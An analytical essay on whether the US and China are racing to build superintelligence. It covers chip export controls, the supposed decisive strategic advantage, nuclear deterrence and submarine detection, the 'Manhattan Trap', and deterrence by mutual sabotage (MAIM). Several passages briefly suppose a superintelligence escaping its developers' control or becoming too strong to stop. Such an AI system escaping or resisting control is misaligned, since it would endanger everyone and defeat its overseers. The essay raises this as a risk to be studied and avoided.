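The Biden and Trump administrations had different ideas of what winning meant. Transformer reports that Biden's officials gave high priority to slowing China down, partly because they feared that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack", and thought it better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to build their own. Nvidia, which had sales at stake, agreed.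 Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, wanted tighter controls.

### What the controls have done

The controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. The limit in those rules was badly drawn, which gave Chinese laboratories a year to stock up. Smugglers have supplied more chips since.

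The shortage of chips has also encouraged Chinese companies and officials to use them more efficiently. Schaefer thinks the controls explain why Beijing now wants to send work to underused data centres through a national network, and to supervise more strictly the local governments that built new centres without enough customers.

Chinese officials are helping domestic chipmakers. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% advantage when officials compare bids. He also describes energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs at some data centres using Chinese processors. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese suppliers, because it would otherwise have had trouble winning government contracts.

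Critics conclude that the controls intensify the rivalry they were meant to manage. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, notes that Beijing drafted its previous five-year plan before the controls, and that the new one is "sharper" and "more security-driven". The timing is consistent with their view, but Chinese leaders had worried about their dependence on foreign chips since at least 2017, so they would have pursued self-reliance anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave private companies a commercial reason to join it.

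Nobody can observe what the Chinese industry would look like without the controls. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, supporters can argue that they would otherwise have caught up, and opponents can argue that the controls have had very little effect. A better test would compare what laboratories achieve with similar amounts of computing power. If Chinese researchers get as much from each chip as Americans do, chips are probably what limits them, and the controls matter more than the gap in months suggests.

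### A race made in America?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that an AI race could be dangerous, and that merely talking about one could be too. They accepted that such talk reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions, but thought it might encourage people to cut corners on safety.

In 2025 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, went further and called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thought the real race to AGI was among mostly American companies, and that many of the people warning about China stood to profit from the warning.

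Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

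Warnings of a race can be self-interested and still true, so evidence from China is a better guide. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the United States and China are in a race to AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and note that AI has not yet seen the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, citing the sale of H200 chips to China. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, and that Chinese AI companies have raised far less than their American rivals. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

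These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer's article is based on a paper that its author wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on ÓhÉigeartaigh's work.

Other analysts do see a Chinese drive for AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, at Georgetown, have argued since 2022 that Chinese institutes with state support are seriously pursuing it by routes that Americans pay less attention to, such as imitating the brain or giving AI a body. Zhu Songchun, who heads one such institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Transformer cites him to show that Chinese researchers are not all in the American race, but he could equally be pursuing the same goal by a different method.

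Chinese companies have also become more open about their ambitions. Liang has said he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Reuters reported that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests it sees their knowledge as a strategic asset. None of this proves that the state has a superintelligence programme, but it would not need one from the start if it could take over a private laboratory later.

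Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join an AI race if Americans keep insisting that one is under way. Trump's Action Plan and the loss of access to American chips already give Chinese officials reason to think one is.

### What would reveal a race to superintelligence?

Official silence about superintelligence is poor evidence that China isn't trying to build it, because a government with a secret programme would also keep quiet. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret programme. She expects official plans to leave out superintelligence 90% of the time if the programme exists, and 95% of the time if it doesn't. When she finds no mention of superintelligence, her estimate falls only to 19%.

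She would learn more by looking for things that are hard to hide. Suppose she searches for a laboratory with exclusive use of an enormous number of chips. If she would miss it half the time when the programme exists, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time when it doesn't, an empty search lowers her estimate from 20% to about 12%. Several kinds of evidence could help in this way:

| What to watch | If China is racing to superintelligence | If it mainly wants to use AI widely |
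|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One or two laboratories get most of the best chips, and other customers go short | Chips are spread among many companies and regions |
| Foreign chips | Beijing buys all it can, even if domestic chipmakers suffer | It accepts slower progress to protect its own chipmakers |
| Research | Leading laboratories stop releasing their best models, and senior researchers stop publishing | Companies keep releasing models to attract users |
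| Money | The state pays for huge training runs with no early commercial use | Funding depends on industrial results |
| Staff | Researchers need security clearances and can't change jobs freely | Ordinary commercial secrecy is enough |

Most of the public evidence in 2026 fits the right-hand column. Li praised Chinese open models in his March work report, and the five-year plan is designed to spread computing power and make it cheaper for small companies. Chinese regulators also discouraged purchases of a foreign chip, the H20, in 2025 and approved another, the H200, only selectively in early 2026, although both would have helped Chinese laboratories train better models. A government would be unlikely to turn such chips away if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, but it might if it expected a long race and feared that Washington would cut off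 the supply partway through.

The advice against travelling to the United States is consistent with China being in the race, but any of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A company may stop releasing its best model because it wants to charge for it, for example. American officials can ask their Chinese counterparts about China's aims in the AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026, but they would still have to check the answers. Even a sincere answer could soon be out of date, since Chinese leaders could change their minds after one impressive American model. They would then need time to gather chips and electricity for a much larger training run, so unusual orders for either might be the first warning.

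## Would the first to build superintelligence gain lasting dominance?

The case for racing rests on the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others for good. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought whoever had it might create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

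Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into advice for Washington in a widely read 2024 essay. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race because, he argues, nobody could regain military parity with the winner. He compares the winner to a Germany that invaded Poland with stealth bombers and modern fighter jets. The article presents Zweibelson's own view, not Marine Corps policy. He also uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, so he doesn't address how a state would get from one to the other.

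The belief in lasting dominance combines five claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research so much that its abilities jump suddenly.
2. A small lead therefore becomes a large one.
3. The leader can turn its lead into military power.
4. That power defeats nuclear deterrence.
5. Rivals can't copy it, counter it or stop it in time.

### When AI does the AI research

Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could help engineers write better software and design better chips, which would produce AI that helps even more. They think using AI coding agents to build new AI may be an early stage of this "intelligence explosion". Zweibelson expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because a system that could do the work of one brilliant researcher could copy itself thousands of times.

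Feedback of this kind doesn't guarantee an explosion, because research may also get harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each generation also requires three times as much work as the last, the time between generations grows from 12 months to 18 and then 27, even though AI is still speeding up research.

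Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are experts' beliefs, formed without any past example to learn from.

AI has already skipped decades of expected progress in at least one field. Generous and colleagues note that between 1994 and 2016 the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached in 2020. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and its designers could check its answers against other measured structures. AI researchers can test many ideas just as easily, but they need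 scarce chips and months of computing to find out whether an idea works in the largest models.

### What six months could be worth

Zweibelson, following Aschenbrenner, warns that a lead of three to six months over China may be too short for the United States to both exploit its AI and make it safe, while one or two years might be enough. If AI makes research ten times as fast during an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress.

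But a rival on the same path would reach the same point six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that time or find some way to hold the rival back. Bostrom therefore thought that the outcome depended greatly on how fast the change happened. If it took only days, the first project would probably finish before the second had its own breakthrough. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

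Rivals can also steal the technology. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the American one. A stolen AI model may be more useful than a stolen blueprint because the thief can run it at once. But running it takes chips, and a thief with a quarter as many as the developer could run only about a quarter as many copies. Theft may therefore give a rival an equally good AI but a smaller AI workforce. Katzke and Futerman point out that stricter security also has drawbacks, since constant surveillance may drive researchers away and a project on one heavily guarded site is easier to bomb.

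Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power mainly through how widely a country uses them, rather than whether it invented them first, and that widespread use takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy partly by training large numbers of engineers and spreading machine tools across many industries. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in developing it will matter little.

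Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI that improves gradually, but think a sudden leap to superintelligence could be an exception. Past technologies were slow to spread, largely because people had to learn to use them and reorganise their work. A superintelligent system might do some of that itself, for example by rewriting a company's software. Ding's history is therefore better evidence about AI that people use as a tool than about AI that could replace the people who have to adopt it.

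### From a design to a weapon

In February 2025 Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd described five hard problems that AGI poses for national security:

- It might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces and economies adopt it.
- It might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.
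- It might become an independent actor that threatens security.
- The pursuit of it might make the world less stable, even before anyone succeeds.

Only the first two support the case for dominance. In a chapter of the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon judges both too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He is more worried about terrorists with biological weapons.

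One of Fearon's reasons is that a weapon requires much more than a good idea. Even if AI invented a brilliant way to coordinate drones, a government would still need factories to build them and officers who knew how to use them. If a weapon took four years to design and six to build and introduce, and AI cut the design work to a week, the armed forces would still wait six years. The atomic bomb was a wonder weapon, but in 1947 the United States had only about a dozen, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin the following year.

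Software avoids most of this delay, so a cyberweapon is the most plausible wonder weapon. Mitre told the Senate that AGI might be good enough at finding flaws in an enemy's networks to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Fearon concedes that a state could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. But he thinks widespread hacking could also make commanders more cautious, because they could never be sure their own systems would work. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, although they warned that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

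Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated a large Iraqi army while losing few troops. Unlike China and Russia, however, Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

### Why an inferior army can still deter

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure or defeat its forces in many places, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation.

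Fearon explains the difference with the example of North Korea. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, an army generally had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy cities even while it is losing the war. The outcome of a war between nuclear powers therefore depends more on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept than on which side is stronger. A country defending its own survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants to conquer it, however rich AI has made the attacker.

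To escape this, the leader would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a defence is harder, because an enemy can overwhelm it with decoys or use missiles that change course at random. An enemy could also smuggle small bombs into the country. A first strike would have to destroy missile submarines, which are usually the hardest weapons to find.

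### Finding ten submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. A modern missile submarine moves slowly and makes very little noise in an ocean noisy with ships, waves and animals. It also leaves faint traces, such as a wake and a slight disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field.

AI could pick these signals out of the background, combine reports from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones to the most promising places. It might also help engineers invent better sensors. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines makes its first deployment, the science would then be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of the class's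 service.

The tenfold speed is their assumption, made to show what is at stake, and there is no public evidence that AI can do this. Generous and colleagues include identifying undersea vehicles among the problems for which anyone can easily check a solution, which would suit AI very well. But a navy has to test its sensors at sea, whereas a mathematician can check a code-breaking method at a desk. The navy can test the sensors on its own submarines, but it won't learn from that how many enemy submarines it is missing.

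False alarms are a large part of why submarines are hard to find. Suppose an attacker divides the ocean into a million squares, ten of which contain a submarine. If its software wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 empty squares, the attacker gets about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct detections. If AI reduced the error rate to one in 100,000, there would be only about ten false alarms, few enough for ships or aircraft to investigate. The defender could then release decoys to increase the number of false alarms again.

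Even very good detection leaves a considerable chance of missing one submarine. As an illustration, suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea and that the attacker finds each one independently, with the same probability. To find all ten, it has to succeed ten times, so at 95% the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The last column of the table assumes that an attack on a submarine the attacker has found succeeds 90% of the time:

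| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of finding and destroying all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 35% |

The consequences of failure are enormous, since a single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

Real detections would probably not be independent, which can greatly change the attacker's chance of finding all ten submarines. Suppose the attacker relies on one kind of sensor that finds all ten in 95% of conditions and none in the rest. It still finds each submarine 95% of the time, but its chance of finding all ten rises from 60% to 95%. If it instead found each submarine 95% of the time but never missed two at once, that chance would be only 50%. AI could well push the chance towards 95%, because the same software would be searching for every submarine.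 But the attacker would then also have a 5% chance of missing all ten, perhaps because the defender had found a way to deceive that software.

Finding a submarine is also much easier than destroying it. Half an hour after it is found, a submarine moving at 10 knots can be anywhere within 5 nautical miles, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After two hours, the area is about 1,260 square nautical miles. The attacker would have to track every submarine until the attacking weapons arrived, and hit all of them at nearly the same time, because the first explosion would warn the rest. It would also have to destroy the enemy's land-based missiles and bombers, and couldn't rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance that a plan with so many untested steps would succeed.

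China's missile submarines protect it less than ten submarines at sea would. It had about six in total in 2025. If two are at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, the attacker will find both about 90% of the time. China's deterrent depends more on missiles in silos and on trucks than on submarines. AI may also help an attacker find the trucks, a possibility that *Against racing to AGI* raises.

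### Could the defenders keep up?

Fearon expects that a country worried about its submarines would respond long before anyone could destroy them all. It could build more decoys, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons on the seabed. A colleague suggested to him that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, where enemy ships can't hunt them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

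Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon uses, argues that combining the data needed to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer. A computer might still find good approximate answers, but these are of little use to an attacker who must not miss a single submarine.

Generous and colleagues are less confident that defenders would have enough time. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and AI might find weaknesses that no modification could repair. They would prefer that the United States prepare many different ways of retaliating, including weapons it developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could stop them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

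The quickest response for a government that feared losing its missiles would be to adopt a policy of launching them as soon as it received warning of an attack. This would take very little time or new technology and would make a first strike far less attractive, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. So AI could make the world more dangerous without giving anyone dominance.

All these countermeasures assume that superintelligence would face limits that people can understand. Fearon doesn't see how to define something that nobody can yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viral disease was before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to rule out a superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence, but not to expect one. Fearon also points out that if AI might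 do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to get it first makes little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with so much power.

A government can worry about dominance even if it thinks dominance is unlikely. Suppose an official gives each of the five claims a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Most governments would make great efforts to avoid a 17% chance of permanent subjection, so the argument for racing can hold even when there is considerable doubt about the claims behind it.

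### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring dominance and that governments know this. They argue that, on those assumptions, an American project would be self-defeating, a problem they call the "Manhattan Trap".

If rivals also believe that the first superintelligence will dominate the world, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave them some reason to fear this in a 2024 essay, in which he hoped democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". China could respond by stealing the technology, which would remove the American lead. If American security prevented the theft, China might attack the data centres, probably with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

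Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this dilemma, but don't think any of them helps. If China hasn't realised what superintelligence could do, there is no race to win. Keeping the project secret would be very difficult, because satellites can detect large data centres and their power supplies. China might refrain from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

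Even if nobody attacked, the Americans might lose control of what they had built, and a system strong enough to defeat every army would be extremely hard to stop. Superintelligence gives one state dominance only if its abilities grow too fast for rivals to keep up, and that speed would also leave researchers very little time to develop new safeguards.

Building superintelligence first might destroy what Americans were trying to protect. The few people controlling a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would have a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, and that a secret, hurried project would be especially hard for Congress or the public to supervise.

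The argument about a Chinese attack is probably the most open to challenge. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over an activity that still looks harmless, and they note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. An American government might therefore hope to build a lead before China took the danger seriously. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the United States has no need to race while China isn't racing, but a government that expects China to start later may not want to wait.

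Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, gives a different reason for moving quickly in the Perry World House and RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals have or intend, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps' argument depends on openness, but states that believe they are competing for permanent dominance have strong reasons to hide their progress.

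The Manhattan Trap also says little about more ordinary aims, such as better cyberweapons or a stronger economy. A government can compete with China for these without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman agree.

Their conclusion that restraint is rational depends heavily on how bad it would be to win. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is more than 1/9, or about 11%. But someone who thinks that American engineers could control a superintelligence, and that American democracy would survive it, might value winning alone at 9, which raises the threshold to 50%. If winning alone is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,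 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a frightened government could still choose to race. In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it continues, and that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if it stops. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Stopping would be the better choice only if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10%. Katzke and Futerman hope that an agreement with verification would achieve this, while supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would rely on the threat of sabotage.

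## Could the threat of sabotage keep states from racing?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in March 2025. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that a great power would spy on a rival's project to build superintelligence and, if necessary, sabotage it. A government that expected this would have less reason to race.

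In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed that countries agree to stop developing frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre operating in breach of the agreement. These airstrikes would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM could begin without one.

### Why a rival would not wait

"The Manhattan Trap" suggests that China might attack an American superintelligence project to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that American engineers might lose control of the system, which could then threaten China as much as the United States. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they trust the engineers to control it.

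An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would probably not reassure rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also doubt that it would reassure Russia. Their essay replies to critics and appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

A worried state can respond by climbing an escalation ladder. The first step is spying, including the theft of models, followed by covert sabotage to slow a project down. The next steps are open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. At the highest step, the state threatens assets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical strikes as a last resort.

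They propose several steps to make this less dangerous. Governments should tell each other what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also separate the few projects that could upset the balance of power from everyday AI services, and let inspectors, perhaps AI systems, confirm which are which. And they should avoid protecting their AI projects so well that rivals can no longer threaten them. The superpowers reasoned similarly about missile defences in the Cold War, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

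MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Deterrence does little against them, since a terrorist group has no large AI project to sabotage. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

The three parts conflict with each other. A company that guards its models well enough to stop criminals also makes spying harder for foreign states, but MAIM depends on spies being able to see what the company is doing. American efforts to stay competitive may also look to Beijing like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

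### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The two work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project, and other assets only as a last resort |
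| When would it act? | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| How visible is the trigger? | Usually very: missiles are in the air | Poorly: research advances gradually and mostly in secret |
| How visible is the response? | Impossible to miss | Anything from a fault that looks accidental to an airstrike |
| Can the threatened side recover? | Not for decades, if at all | Often, by restarting the work or rebuilding the data centre |

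The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is whether a government can safely wait after an unclear warning. Under MAD it can, because enough of its weapons would survive an attack to let it retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits may find that its rival already has a superintelligence able to block any sabotage. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAIM makes striking first the official plan, and in his view the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain from striking first.

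*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear half of this contrast into a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of striking. An attack is worthwhile only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

With π = 10%, *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. Doubling the damage from retaliation raises that threshold to 18,100, so fear of retaliation keeps the peace. But in the paper's model of a race to AGI, a state that holds back doesn't make disaster any less likely, so the prospect of a much worse disaster gives it no extra reason to hold back. MAIM could be seen as an attempt to add a penalty for going ahead.

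Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, were among the critics of MAIM. Their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* doubts that MAIM could match the reliable retaliation of MAD, or that a victim would know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither. They argue that a state disables a threatening project to remove the threat, not to retaliate, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if it never learns who was responsible.

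That is a fair answer, but it conflicts with their claim that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes sabotage for a faulty cooling system won't know it has been warned.

Their own comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This is a closer match than MAD because the United States aimed to wreck a programme before it succeeded. But Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States and Iran were also at war within months of the essay's publication, though their disputes went well beyond the nuclear programme.

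### When is the threat credible?

A rival will take a threat of sabotage seriously only if carrying it out would leave the threatening state better off than doing nothing. A simple test uses five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's project succeeds, which here includes building a superintelligence that then escapes control. *L* is the loss the threatening state would suffer as a result. *C* is the cost of the sabotage itself, *q* the probability that it leads to war, and *W* the cost of that war. The threat is credible when

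*pL* > *C* + *qW*.

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the test works, and nobody knows the real ones:

| | Cyberattack on an advanced project | Missile strike on an early project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds (*p*) | 50% | 10% |
| Loss if it does (*L*) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the sabotage (*C*) | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of war (*q*) | 5% | 30% |
| Cost of war (*W*) | 150 | 150 |
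| Expected loss from doing nothing (*pL*) | 50 | 10 |
| Expected cost of acting (*C* + *qW*) | 9.5 | 55 |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | No |

On these assumptions, a state would launch the cyberattack against any project with more than a 9.5% chance of success, but would fire missiles only at one with more than a 55% chance. This is why the lower rungs of the ladder are so important to MAIM. For the same reason, *Against racing to AGI*, which generally prefers deterrence to a race, warns that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, leaving only the threat of missiles.

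The test assumes that sabotage stops the project completely. If the cyberattack only reduces the rival's chance of success from 50% to 45%, the attacker loses more by attacking (9.5 points) than it saves (5 points).

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter states from racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to the MAIM paper, argues that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a racing state, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. The state's expected gain is still 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, and it would keep going unless sabotage was more than 95% likely to work.

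The threatening state could add a punishment. If every act of sabotage came with 40 points of further harm, the racing state would expect to lose 17 points and should stop. But the attack would then extend beyond the AI project, making war more likely. David Abecassis, who works at MIRI but gives his own views in its *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks MAIM would probably have to include such punishment, because sabotage alone can't guarantee that a project fails. He adds, in MAIM's favour, that governments tend to dislike risk. One that faces an 80% chance of losing an enormous investment might give up even when the average result favours going on.

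Hendrycks and Khoja aim only to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify. They think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, since that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less risky research methods.

### No clear line

A deterrent threat normally comes with a line the other side must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing that line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.

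Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late, because once AI is improving itself without human help, the rival may be very close to the outcome everyone fears. A state can also easily approach the line in small steps. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's research 10% faster each month. Each month looks much like the last, but after two years the laboratory is working almost ten times as fast. If AI coding agents are already an early stage of this process, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, a government would have to decide which month justified an attack.

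Drawing the line earlier is also hard. A company that trains a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at AI research too. A foreign government has to judge the company's intentions and its models' capabilities from outside. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training them.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which of its drones or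 jets NATO would shoot down, and is probably more careful as a result.

These examples all concern events that both sides can see. Russia knows when its aircraft enter NATO airspace, and everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. A vague threat about something hidden is much harder to obey and harder to enforce.

### Hidden progress and false alarms

Inspections would make the line easier to enforce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of an attack would persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and rivals would accept inspections only if the threat had already worked. Spying may partly solve this problem, since spies can see something without inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax.

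Imperfect spying leads to false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival's project is dangerously advanced, and that analysts would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is only about 32%. If a dangerous project were certain to succeed, a 32% chance would be enough to justify the cyberattack in the earlier example but not the missile strike. About two in three such cyberattacks would hit a project that wasn't dangerous.

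The speed of AI progress is the other difficulty. Abecassis fears that self-improving AI could advance too quickly for a rival to identify the danger and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections the rival would have months or years. Delaney notes that MAIM can work only if progress is slow enough for China to notice in time, but fast enough that China can't keep up and so has a reason to attack. He also thinks China may be caught off guard because many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

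### Can sabotage stop a project?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their argument, each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks could also fail. Abecassis points out that developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Different companies also use different equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

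He has also seen the idea tried in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. Players on the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both went on developing AI at a slower pace. He hadn't yet seen sabotage stop development. A few games can't show what governments would do, but they suggest that sabotage could become a routine part of a race.

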